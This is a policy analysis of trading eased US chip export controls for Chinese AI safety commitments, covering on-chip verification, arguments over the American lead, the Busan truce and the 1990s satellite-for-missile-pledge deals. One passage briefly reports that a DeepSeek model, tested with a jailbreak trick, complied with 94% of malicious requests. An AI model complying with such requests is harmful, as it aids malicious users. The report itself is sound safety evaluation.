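Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. Counting from April 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest. A limit on training runs agreed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspections and rough outside estimates.

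Developers could also stay within a limit while defeating its purpose. They could train a very large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that complies, or they could split the work among several sites or providers. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that training BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ calculations, could in theory have passed as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. Some start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. It is unclear whether that method can keep up with the frontier. If it can, even good inspections of large data centres would miss this kind of training.

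McGuire's claim comes closest to the truth on training limits, which no one could verify to a high standard today. "Impossible" is still too strong, because designs and timetables exist for solving the main parts of the problem. But a president who signed such a limit now would be relying on American intelligence agencies to check compliance.

### Checks that only some chips would carry

Washington could add these checks as it eases the chip controls, by letting China buy only chips that report their location and, later, only chips with guarantee processors. A software update could perhaps let the H200s waiting in Hong Kong run a location check, but they have no guarantee processors. The calculation counters in Nvidia's H100-generation chips are for debugging, so a determined owner could tamper with them. Beijing would object to American-designed functions in its data centres.

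Chinese-made chips would not carry compliance checks unless Beijing required them. If all the H200s that Reuters counted in Hong Kong entered the mainland with checks installed, they would provide about two-fifths of the compute added by those H200s and Huawei's 2026 chips combined. The monitored share would be even lower after counting the chips China already has. A developer who wanted to exceed a training limit could do so on Huawei's processors, although training would go badly and slowly at first before improving.

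Monitoring that misses Chinese-made chips matters little for a promise not to resell American ones. Promises about open-weight releases need no chip monitoring, because outsiders can see the releases whatever hardware produced them. A training limit, however, could not be verified unless inspectors also accounted for Chinese chips. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, including hardware without guarantee processors. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023, so tracking their output is manageable, but it would require foreign inspectors inside the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

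The concessions that Beijing probably values most would make checking harder, because imported memory and lithography machines would let China make more of its own processors, which checks built into American chips would not cover. Washington could ask for access to SMIC's production lines in return for the machines, a far larger demand than anything the two governments have discussed. It would have to ask early, because it has leverage only while China needs foreign equipment. In Ansari's pessimistic case, advanced chipmaking becomes less concentrated by about 2032, roughly when the first guarantee processors might be in wide use.

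## Would easing controls reward pressure and waste leverage?

If the controls give the most leverage while China still needs foreign equipment, Washington should bargain early. But McGuire argued in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 Beijing summit that Washington should concede nothing on chips while China thinks it can catch up, and should meanwhile make catching up harder.

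### McGuire's case for pressing harder

McGuire thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about a terrorist with a dangerous model. They would refuse any limit that slowed them down, and would regard it as a form of arms control, which they distrust. He sees three ways to change their minds:

- Washington could loosen the chip controls and let China catch up, then hope that Beijing kept its promises and did not turn its stronger models against the United States.
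- It could close every gap in the controls so that the American lead grew, a policy he calls "maximum pressure".
- It could leave the controls alone and wait for an AI disaster bad enough to change Beijing's priorities. The Cuban Missile Crisis did this for Washington and Moscow, which signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests nine months later.

He thinks maximum pressure is the only responsible policy. If China were far behind and saw American AI as a grave threat, it would sign a deal to limit American AI. It would comply because American models would be good enough to detect cheating.

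McGuire's deal is therefore also an exchange, but Washington would accept "even modest constraints" on its own AI instead of shipping chips. It is doubtful that a president would agree to this. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause America to lose its lead, and a longer lead would reduce a president's need to make concessions.

Some events since May may count against McGuire. He wrote that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. According to Bessent, the November understanding also covers other military decisions. The September incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, but it came about without a crisis or a wider American lead. Beijing gave up little in either step, though, so they are a poor test of McGuire's view.

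Like McGuire, Bessent thinks the lead matters. According to Domino Theory, he told CNBC in May that he doubted the two countries would be having these talks if China were as far ahead as America was.

### Anthropic's argument about a narrow lead

In a policy memo published that month, *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and skip safety tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and says safety talks with China go best when the American advantage is large.

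Anthropic's conduct gives the argument some support. During the limited release of Mythos in April, Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had been about to publish an equally capable model, holding Mythos back would have harmed Anthropic more and protected fewer people.

But a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing one another. Even in Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028, several American labs are at the frontier. Washington could slow them all with regulation, and McGuire told Politico that tighter export controls would let the US government write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. So far the lead has not had that effect on the Trump administration.

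Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. His rebuttal to Anthropic, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, when competitors cannot see one another's progress, adding teams makes a race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at higher ones. This result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, so it weakens Anthropic's claim only slightly.

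Anthropic also reports that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It adds that when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic cites these figures as a reason to stay ahead, but they are also a reason to want a safety commitment from China, because the developers who now do the least would have to change the most to keep a promise to test models and withhold dangerous ones.

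Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. In its hopeful scenario, Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies", so Anthropic would no longer face these cheaper rivals almost everywhere else. A Fudan University centre similarly complained that the policy proposals in another Anthropic essay could not be wholly separated from the company's business. That is a good reason to look for the same argument from people who don't sell AI models, such as McGuire.

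### Rare earths and the Busan truce

Opponents of the trade can also point to a recent case in which Chinese pressure seems to have worked. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, electronics and weapons, and it put export controls on some of them in April 2025. On 29 September, BIS announced the affiliates rule, which widened its blacklist. Ten days later China greatly widened its own controls, adding some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

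Trump and Xi settled the dispute at the end of October in Busan, South Korea. Each government published its own list of what had been agreed, and Tracking People's Daily's *US Factsheet Outlines China's Pledges as Part of Trump-Xi Deal* sets out both:

| Subject | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year | Suspended its October controls for a year. The White House adds general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
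| Tariffs | Cut the fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points and kept another 24 points on hold for a year | Suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025, by the White House account |
| Shipping | Suspended its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year | Suspended its countermeasures |
| Other items, by the White House account | | Would buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028, control fentanyl chemicals and end its investigations of American chip companies |

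China's suspension took effect on 7 November, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025), and the American one three days later. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) describes the delay of the affiliates rule as one of Washington's "key concessions". The delay went further than a deal with China required. BIS suspended the whole rule, so the affiliates of blacklisted firms in every other country benefited too, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

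Whether Beijing came out ahead depends on which government's list is right. If the Chinese commerce ministry's list is right, each side shelved the measure it had announced that autumn, which left China's April controls on rare earths in place. If the White House's list is right, the general licences amounted to removing the April controls and some older ones, so Beijing gave up more on export controls than Washington did.

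Later events fit the Chinese version a little better. In November 2026 China extended the suspension of its rare-earth controls, rather than lifting them, to 10 January 2027, the same date to which BIS had extended its own suspension. Beijing also extended a separate suspension of limits on minerals bound for the United States until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It has kept the power to restrict both rare earths and these minerals.

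Beijing's larger reward probably came after the truce, which gave Washington a reason not to annoy China. In February 2026 the administration shelved several technology curbs before a planned summit. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits that year while Xi had strengthened his position. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China wins concessions faster by restricting something America needs than by asking for them.

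The episode is weaker evidence on other points. China's retaliation was a response to the affiliates rule, which was itself new pressure. The truce did not permanently stop Washington from tightening controls. BIS restricted rented compute in November 2026, and days later China still extended the suspension of its mineral export controls.

Unlike the exchange at Busan, a safety deal would reward China for a promise about its own companies. That would give Beijing a reason to delay safety rules it would have adopted anyway. In July, for example, Chinese officials were already discussing with companies possible limits on overseas access to Chinese models. An American offer to ease controls in return for those limits might be the best argument in Beijing for not imposing them yet.

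*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a 2025 paper from the conservative think tank American Compass, describes 25 years in which Western firms shared technology in return for access to the Chinese market, then lost that market once Chinese firms had learned enough. The paper calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, arguing that no one can separate their civilian uses from military ones. Its history is about companies rather than governments, and those companies had no enforceable promise from Beijing. It is still a fair warning about deals in which one side hands over something permanent in return for something the other can withdraw.

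### What is unspent leverage worth?

Supporters of easing usually reply that leverage has no value if it is never used. McGuire wants the AI dialogue to exclude export controls. If the controls stay whatever Beijing does about safety, better behavior won't get them eased. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade, but does not say what Washington would then offer or how it would know the lead was large enough.

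McGuire and Anthropic have a good answer to negotiators who call the controls unused leverage. They value the controls mainly for keeping China behind, whether or not anyone is negotiating, so they would say these negotiators misunderstand the controls' purpose. Bessent gave a similar reason for refusing better chips in November.

Supporters also say the leverage is shrinking, because controls push China to build its own supply. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* traces the disagreement to hawks' assumption that American technology will stay ahead. Their critics think strict controls encourage rival products that may one day surpass it. Ding adds that supply chains reorganize around controls, which makes later controls less effective.

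Forecasts provide some evidence for this. In late 2025, American Compass cited a SemiAnalysis prediction that Huawei would make 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 430,000, along with about a million chips of newer designs.

Anthropic answers that Beijing's chip drive began years before the American controls, so the controls did not create it, and that the gap between Chinese and American production is growing anyway. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output, measured in computing power, falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Both sides can be right, because Chinese production can grow quickly while American production grows faster. A negotiator's leverage depends on how badly China wants the goods, and a widening gap could make it want them more.

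### Triolo's objection

Replying to Anthropic's memo, Paul Triolo warned that denying China technology would make safety talks harder. In a passage quoted by Domino Theory, he complained that the memo does not explain how the talks could survive "sharper competitive denial". He also objected to publicly blaming China's progress on theft and loopholes.

ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes how Chinese commentators responded to American accusations that Chinese labs copy American models. Many called the accusations a bad-faith political attack and used a phrase meaning "the thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its own models on data scraped from the internet.

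Triolo made a broader case in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), arguing that the controls had provoked China's retaliation on rare earths and blocked any worldwide safety regime, which cannot work without China. He also feared that a race for decisive advantage could end in war, because a belief that American companies were close to human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan could lead Beijing to act against the island. Triolo noted that Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and a firm supporter of the controls, had warned in 2017 that a US-China race could lead to a safety catastrophe. Anthropic still says that races are dangerous, but it now proposes to get far enough ahead that there is no race.

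Triolo's claim that the controls have blocked cooperation is too strong. In the same article, he recalls a meeting he attended in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its AI safety institute, more than two years after the first big American controls. Ng reported that in November 2026, in the week of the new limits on rented compute, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

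But a warm welcome for a president does not mean that Chinese engineers will share their test methods. On technical exchanges, Triolo's subject, the evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the Chinese side complained about chips instead of discussing technical risks. McGuire reads that meeting as proof that Beijing wants talks only to get chips, though Triolo could read it as proof that the controls keep the two sides from discussing anything else.

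### The dispute as an inequality

Much of this argument comes down to four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that China keeps its promise, *S* the safety gained if it does, *L* the American lead lost by easing the controls, and *C* the cost of the precedent, meaning the extra pressure that Beijing and others would apply after seeing it work. The trade is worth making if

*p* × *S* > *L* + *C*

The quantities can all be measured in months of American lead. *S* is the number of months Washington would give up for a promise it was certain China would keep, and it should count only what China would not have done anyway. *L*, the lead lost by easing controls, is not multiplied by a probability because Washington loses it whether or not China cheats.

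The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works, and nobody in the debate has proposed them.

| | *p* | *S* | *p* × *S* | *L* | *C* | Net result, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the trade | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | +3 |
| Opponent | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −7 |

The supporter and the opponent value safety equally but reach opposite answers, because the supporter would accept the trade at any chance of compliance above 30%, while the opponent would need more than 90%.

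Changing one number at a time shows which disagreements matter most. If the supporter shared the opponent's doubts about compliance, the gain would fall to 2 against a cost of 3, and the trade would fail. It would also fail if the supporter accepted the opponent's estimate of the lost lead, with a gain of 6 against a cost of 7. If the supporter accepted only the opponent's view of the precedent, the trade would still pass, with a gain of 6 against a cost of 5. The opponent would have to change position on both compliance and the lost lead before the trade looked worthwhile. With these numbers, the lesson of Busan could change the result only if the decision were already close.

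The values also depend on the deal. A promise not to publish dangerous model weights should get a higher *p* than a limit on training runs, which is much harder to check. Selling China more H200s would barely reduce the US lead but would win almost no promise in return, while selling it advanced lithography machines would reduce the lead a great deal. Someone could reasonably support one version of the trade and reject another.

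How soon powerful AI arrives matters too. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and if that is right, a lead of a few months that year could be very valuable. Ding thinks armies and economies take much longer to absorb a new technology, as they did with electricity, although he allows that AI that speeds up its own development might be an exception. On his view, *L* is small, and pushing China towards its own chips does a lot of harm in the long run.

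Triolo would add the risk of war to the inequality. If continued pressure raises that risk, avoiding the increase is a benefit of the deal and belongs on the left side. On the opponent's numbers, that benefit would have to be worth more than seven months of lead to change the answer.

### Selling now or later

Suppose Chinese supply grows so fast that the withheld goods lose a quarter of their value to China every year. Beijing would then promise less for them, and the goods would also do less for Chinese AI, so *S* and *L* would both shrink by a quarter a year. *C* would stay the same, because other governments would learn the same lesson from a small concession as from a large one. The net results would be:

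| Years of waiting | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.00 | −7.00 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −6.00 |
| 2 | +1.25 | −5.25 |
| 3 | +0.69 | −4.69 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −3.95 |

For the supporter, the trade loses a third of its value in the first year and is worthless by the fifth, while for the opponent it becomes less harmful but never good. Shrinking leverage is therefore a reason to hurry only for people who already think the trade is worth making. It should not persuade McGuire unless he also changes his mind about compliance or the lost lead.

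Leverage would decline at different rates for different goods, faster for imported memory than for lithography. If Anthropic's figures are right, China's need for finished chips may even grow. A supporter of the exchange could then get a better promise by waiting, but would have none in the meantime.

The same calculation can be applied to McGuire's alternative, pressure without chip sales. Suppose pressure raised the chance of compliance to 0.6, and in return Washington accepted limits on its own AI that shortened its lead by two months. The result would be 6 − 2 = +4, better than the supporter's +3 for a deal today. But pressure might fail, so it would be the better choice only if it had more than a 75% chance of working. Counting the years without an agreement, or the risk of war that worries Triolo, would raise that threshold.

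Much depends on how Beijing responds when Washington tightens the controls, and its two most recent responses differed. In October 2025 Beijing retaliated within ten days, and Washington backed down within weeks. In November 2026 Beijing extended its truce measures and kept talking. Unless BIS extends its suspension again in January, the affiliates rule's licence requirements will return, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Beijing will then have to choose between retaliating and continuing to talk.

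## What happened when satellite launches were traded for missile promises?

How likely China is to keep its promise matters a great deal in that dispute, and earlier deals offer some evidence. Between 1991 and 2002, the United States repeatedly lifted sanctions on China, or agreed to consider letting American-built satellites fly on Chinese rockets, after Beijing promised not to spread missile technology. Mallaby and others now propose a similar trade for AI, easing export controls in return for a nonproliferation commitment.

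The Congressional Research Service's *China*, updated in October 2003, gives the fullest chronology. The Reagan administration approved the first satellite launches in 1988. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China but let the president waive the suspension in the national interest. A separate law required sanctions on foreign companies that traded in certain missile technology, and those sanctions could also block satellite exports.

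Both governments measured the promises against the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that supplier countries set up in 1987. Members agree to refuse nearly all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These missiles and their main subsystems are Category I. Category II covers the parts, materials and technology listed in the regime's annex.

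### Two bargains over one missile

In June 1991 the first Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies for sending Pakistan technology related to the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. One of the companies, China Great Wall, sold the satellite launches. That November, after a visit by Secretary of State James Baker, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China "intends to abide" by the Missile Technology Control Regime. In February 1992 it said China would "act in accordance with the guidelines and parameters" of the regime once Washington lifted the sanctions. Bush waived them on 23 March. In September he cleared five more satellite projects, along with parts he had refused to clear the year before for a Chinese satellite.

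The two governments disagreed about what China had promised. Baker told reporters that the promise covered the M-11, while Chinese officials argued that the missile's 280-kilometre range put it below the 300-kilometre limit. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) explains the American answer, which was that the M-11 flies 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload but would fly more than 300 with only 500 kilograms.

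In November 1992 China may have shipped M-11s or related technology to Pakistan. Bush had decided two months earlier to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and both Wolfsthal and the Congressional Research Service think China may have been retaliating. If so, the promise failed because of a dispute it did not cover.

On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration found that China had shipped M-11 equipment, though not complete missiles, and imposed two-year sanctions on 11 Chinese defence and aerospace organisations. American satellite makers lobbied against the sanctions. Norman Augustine, the chairman of Martin Marietta, wrote to Vice President Al Gore that they made American firms look like "an unreliable supplier". In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites, which helped three satellites get licences nine months before China made any new promises. Wolfsthal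 saw no noticeable effect on Chinese behaviour.

Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen reached a deal on 4 October 1994. Under the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), Washington would first lift the sanctions, and China would then export no ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. That wording was meant to settle the argument over the M-11, because it was based on a missile's actual capability rather than its advertised range. It was also stricter than the MTCR, which leaves members some room for exceptions. Washington waived the sanctions on 1 November, almost ten months before they would have expired.

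Christopher called the ban "global and verifiable" and "not ambiguous", according to Scherr (1994), in *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*. But the State Department's fact sheet didn't explain how to verify it, and Wolfsthal noticed that Qian and his aides never mentioned the M-11. Washington had made concessions twice for nearly the same promise, since, according to Wolfsthal, the agreement was identical to the one China had made with the Bush administration apart from the "inherently capable" clause.

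By 1998, American officials agreed that China had sold no complete missiles or major subsystems since its 1994 pledge, according to *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China* (Diamond, 1998). But Chinese suppliers had reportedly kept sending parts and technology to Iran and Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the State Department had told Congress that China accepted the MTCR's guidelines but not its annex, which lists the goods the guidelines cover.

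### The offer China refused

In 1998 the Clinton administration tried to buy a broader promise with a larger concession. A secret White House memo of 12 March set out the terms, and the Washington Times printed it 11 days later. As Diamond (1998), in *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime*, recounts, China would have to:

- stop exporting anything the MTCR controls to countries outside the regime;
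- set up effective controls on missile exports;
- end all help to Iran's ground-to-ground missile programmes.

In return, the United States would support China's membership of the MTCR, sign an agreement on scientific space cooperation and raise the number of American satellites that China could launch. It would also waive the Tiananmen suspension for all future launches at once, instead of project by project. A launch could be worth $40 million to $100 million.

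China refused, evidently because it valued its missile trade more than additional launches. A US official told Diamond that Beijing still saw political value in the trade and had long objected to suppliers' cartels. China also complained that Washington sold missiles and long-range fighter-bombers to any country it wished, while calling similar Chinese sales proliferation.

Washington had more success with a nuclear promise. In October 1997 Jiang Zemin, China's president, pledged in writing to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, and Clinton agreed to activate a dormant agreement that would let American companies sell China nuclear reactors. In January 1998, while Congress was reviewing the decision before it took effect, American intelligence overheard an Iranian official and a Chinese state company negotiating the sale of a chemical used to prepare uranium for enrichment. When Washington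 protested, Beijing replied that the chemical was not on any international control list, but promised that the sale would not go ahead.

Diamond took this as a sign of how much Beijing wanted the nuclear agreement, which took effect on 18 March. By February 2001, the director of central intelligence had dropped an earlier observation that the Iran pledge appeared to be holding. The timing suggests that Beijing was more careful while it was waiting for the agreement, though one blocked sale is weak evidence.

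### What the launches leaked

The launches also caused a security problem unrelated to whether China kept its promises. Chinese rockets exploded in January 1995 and February 1996, destroying satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Loral. After the second explosion, insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause. Loral led a review committee that included Hughes, and 22 Chinese participants attended its second meeting, in Beijing. In May 1996 the committee's draft report reached the Chinese side before the State Department had seen it.

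In 1997 a classified Pentagon study concluded that the two companies had helped China improve the guidance of its nuclear missiles and that "United States national security has been harmed". In April 1998 The New York Times reported on a criminal investigation. On 20 May the House of Representatives voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China, though the ban did not become law. It also voted 417 to 4 for a non-binding measure urging the administration not to use space cooperation as an incentive for better Chinese behaviour on proliferation. The Heritage Foundation's *Commercial Space Cooperation Should Not Harm National Security* similarly argued that the risks would stay too high unless the administration gave security more weight.

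The House also set up a select committee of five Republicans and four Democrats, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox. The committee unanimously approved its report in December 1998 and published a declassified version in May 1999. It found that Hughes and Loral had passed on missile design information and know-how without the required licences, and that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help with future ballistic missiles. The main concern in a government review cited by the committee was that Chinese engineers had learned Western methods of diagnosing failures, which they could apply to any rocket. The committee cleared a third company, Motorola, of helping China design a device for releasing several satellites from one rocket.

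It is less certain how much this helped China's military. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed that the information could improve future Chinese missiles, but found no evidence of American technology in those already deployed. It thought help from other foreign sources probably mattered more. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said the transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". Four experts at Stanford University published a critique of the Cox report.

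Loral and Hughes denied breaking the law. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002 without admitting the charges. In 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty and acknowledged that helping a launch operator could aid missile development.

By then Congress had changed the law. The defence authorisation act that Clinton signed on 17 October 1998 returned satellites from Commerce Department control to the State Department's munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. It required companies to get a licence to investigate a failed launch and the president to justify each waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions in detail. Congress also declared in the act (*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*) that the United States should issue no "blanket waiver" for launches on Chinese rockets. Clinton's negotiators had offered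 Beijing such a waiver in March 1998.

China carried out four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years. In February 1999 the administration refused Hughes a licence for a large satellite project because it feared the Chinese military would use the satellite. American satellite makers blamed the stricter rules for a fall in their share of orders for high-orbit satellites, from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000.

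### The pledge of November 2000

The State Department stopped processing satellite licences for China in February 2000. On 21 November the two governments announced another exchange. According to the translation in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), the Chinese foreign ministry said that China had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The ministry also promised to publish a comprehensive list of controlled items, including goods with civilian uses, "at an early date". That addressed the main gap in the 1994 promise, which had covered only whole missiles.

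In return, the State Department (2000) waived sanctions for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. It also resumed processing satellite licences, without promising to approve any, and agreed to discuss extending the agreement that governed commercial launches.

Washington also announced that Chinese organisations had sent Pakistan complete missiles, a finding the Clinton administration took eight years to reach. It sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian recipients, but with little economic effect because both countries were already under American sanctions (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). A State Department official told Scoblic that the test would be how China carried out the pledge. Another told CBS News that the pledge could "certainly make a big impact" on Iran's missile development.

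The Washington Times reported in August 2001 that a Chinese company had sent 12 shipments of missile parts to Pakistan in the first months of that year. Talks between experts in Beijing that month failed to settle the matter. On 1 September the State Department imposed two-year sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. American law extended the penalty to all Chinese government work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft, so the sanctions also blocked satellite licences.

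The new pledge was unclear about contracts that Chinese companies had already signed. On his way to Shanghai in October, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that Beijing would have to address American concerns about those contracts, according to Arms Control Today (2001). Arms Control Today also reported that the sanctioned company was privately owned, which raises the question of how far Beijing could be held to a promise about firms it did not own. An AI safety deal would raise the same question, since many leading Chinese AI developers are private.

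China published its missile export rules on 25 August 2002, 21 months after promising them (Gordon 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*). It modelled the control list on the MTCR's. This time Washington did not reopen the launch trade. In September 2003 it sanctioned the arms maker NORINCO, and the sanctions blocked satellite exports for another two years.

### Did China keep its word?

Based on the public evidence, China kept its narrow 1994 promise not to sell complete missiles. The complete M-11s in Washington's 2000 finding were probably the ones it suspected China of shipping in 1992, after the first promise but before the 1994 one. Senator Jesse Helms, a leading critic of the bargain, therefore went too far when he wrote in July 2001 that "none of these pledges has been honored".

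Chinese suppliers instead helped Pakistan make its own missiles. American intelligence reported that in the second half of 2003 they were helping Pakistan move towards serial production of solid-fuel missiles. They were still supplying missile-related items in 2011, though American intelligence described these suppliers as "primarily private". Pakistan may also have needed fewer complete missiles as its own industry improved, so the promise may not be the only reason sales of complete missiles ended.

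China's 2002 export rules were a more lasting gain, since they survived the end of the launch trade. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, written before the rules appeared, described "a nascent export control system" that China had been building since 1994. The rules gave Chinese officials a legal basis for stopping a sale, but they did not stop all the transfers. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, and the members had still not admitted it a decade later.

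Wolfsthal argued in 1994 that sanctions were more likely to change China's behaviour than selling it technology regardless of how it behaved. Later events mostly support this. China published its export rules while American sanctions were in force, and it cancelled the chemical sale to Iran while the nuclear agreement was still pending. Diplomacy could also explain the timing of the rules, because Jiang was due to meet President George W. Bush that October and Beijing often made nonproliferation gestures before summits.

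Because sanctions were compulsory once the president found that a transfer had happened, an administration that wanted good relations had a reason to delay the finding. Evidence about secret shipments is rarely conclusive, so officials could always ask for more. Diamond reports that Clinton's officials hesitated to impose sanctions for fear of upsetting what they saw as an improving record. In 1998 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on whether the administration had deliberately refused to impose sanctions the law required.

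China did best on a promise about whole missiles, which are large and easy to define, and much worse on parts and know-how, so its record doesn't support a single estimate of the chance that it would keep an AI promise. A promise not to publish dangerous model weights would be more like the promise about whole missiles, if both sides agreed on the threshold for "dangerous", while a promise not to help another country's developers build dangerous models would be more like those on parts and know-how.

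### Where chips differ from launches

A trade in chips would differ from the trade in launches in several ways:

- **Washington could refuse each launch.** Between 1989 and 1998 presidents issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects, and each satellite also needed an export licence. If China broke its word, Washington could hold back the next satellite, and China lost the income. Delivered chips would give it no such hold, though rented compute would.
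- **Launches were worth much less.** At $100 million each, the 11 high-orbit launches that a 1995 agreement allowed would have brought China $1.1 billion over several years. Nvidia sold China more than twice that in licensed chips in a single quarter of 2026. Chips give Washington a bigger inducement to offer, but also give American companies a stronger reason to lobby against withdrawing it.
- **The military benefit of launches was a side effect.** China gained know-how mainly when American engineers helped to explain accidents, and Washington could limit this with monitors and stricter licences. With chips, the thing China buys is itself useful to its military.
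- **Open-weight releases are public.** American intelligence took years to establish what Chinese companies had shipped to Pakistan, but it would see a forbidden open-weight release at once.
- **China has a substitute for American chips.** Chinese AI developers can partly fall back on Huawei. China's launch business had no comparable fallback, because American companies built most of the world's high-orbit commercial satellites in 1997 and many others contained American parts.

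## Would Beijing trust the offer to last?

The satellite trade also gave Beijing a reason to doubt Washington. Congress tightened the licensing law for satellite exports in 1998, mainly because two American companies had leaked technical information to China, and within two years China had no commercial launches left.

Beijing would have to assume that Washington could cut off export licences, spare parts or rented compute whenever it liked, but chips already in China could not be recovered if Beijing broke its promise. A concession that is easier to cancel therefore feels safer to Americans but is worth less to China.

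A Chinese official could have any of three doubts about the offer:

- Washington is not sincere, and wants safety rules as another way to hold China back.
- The president means it, but he or his successor will cancel it.
- The offer is sincere and would last, but accepting it would make Chinese AI dependent on an American supplier.

### The H20 and the "back door"

Nvidia built the H20 to comply with American export rules, but Washington barred its sale to China in April 2025, leaving the company with about $2.5 billion of chips it could not deliver. Washington reversed the ban in July. Within about two weeks, Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican, had written to the commerce secretary that the ban was right and that the Commerce Department "must hold the line", and senior Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer, had sent their own letter. Chinese officials could therefore see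 members of both parties trying to undo the concession almost as soon as Washington made it.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the same chip and told it to explain the security risks and hand over supporting material, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In the translation given in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features. It also claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

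Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator did not name the experts, and the Chip Security Act, the bill behind the tracking demand, had not moved since May. This is thin evidence about the H20 itself, but the bill is better evidence about later chips, because its sponsors wanted to require location checks.

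The episode became famous for a commentary titled "How can I trust you, Nvidia?". Many outlets, including Asia News Network in *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* (2025), attributed it to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, called it "an attack-dog tactic" and found that it never ran in the printed paper. A young editor had posted it on the newspaper's WeChat account with a chatty video, without the byline that marks the leadership's settled view.

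Ten days after the summons, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that the H20 was "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). It added that buyers could choose not to buy it.

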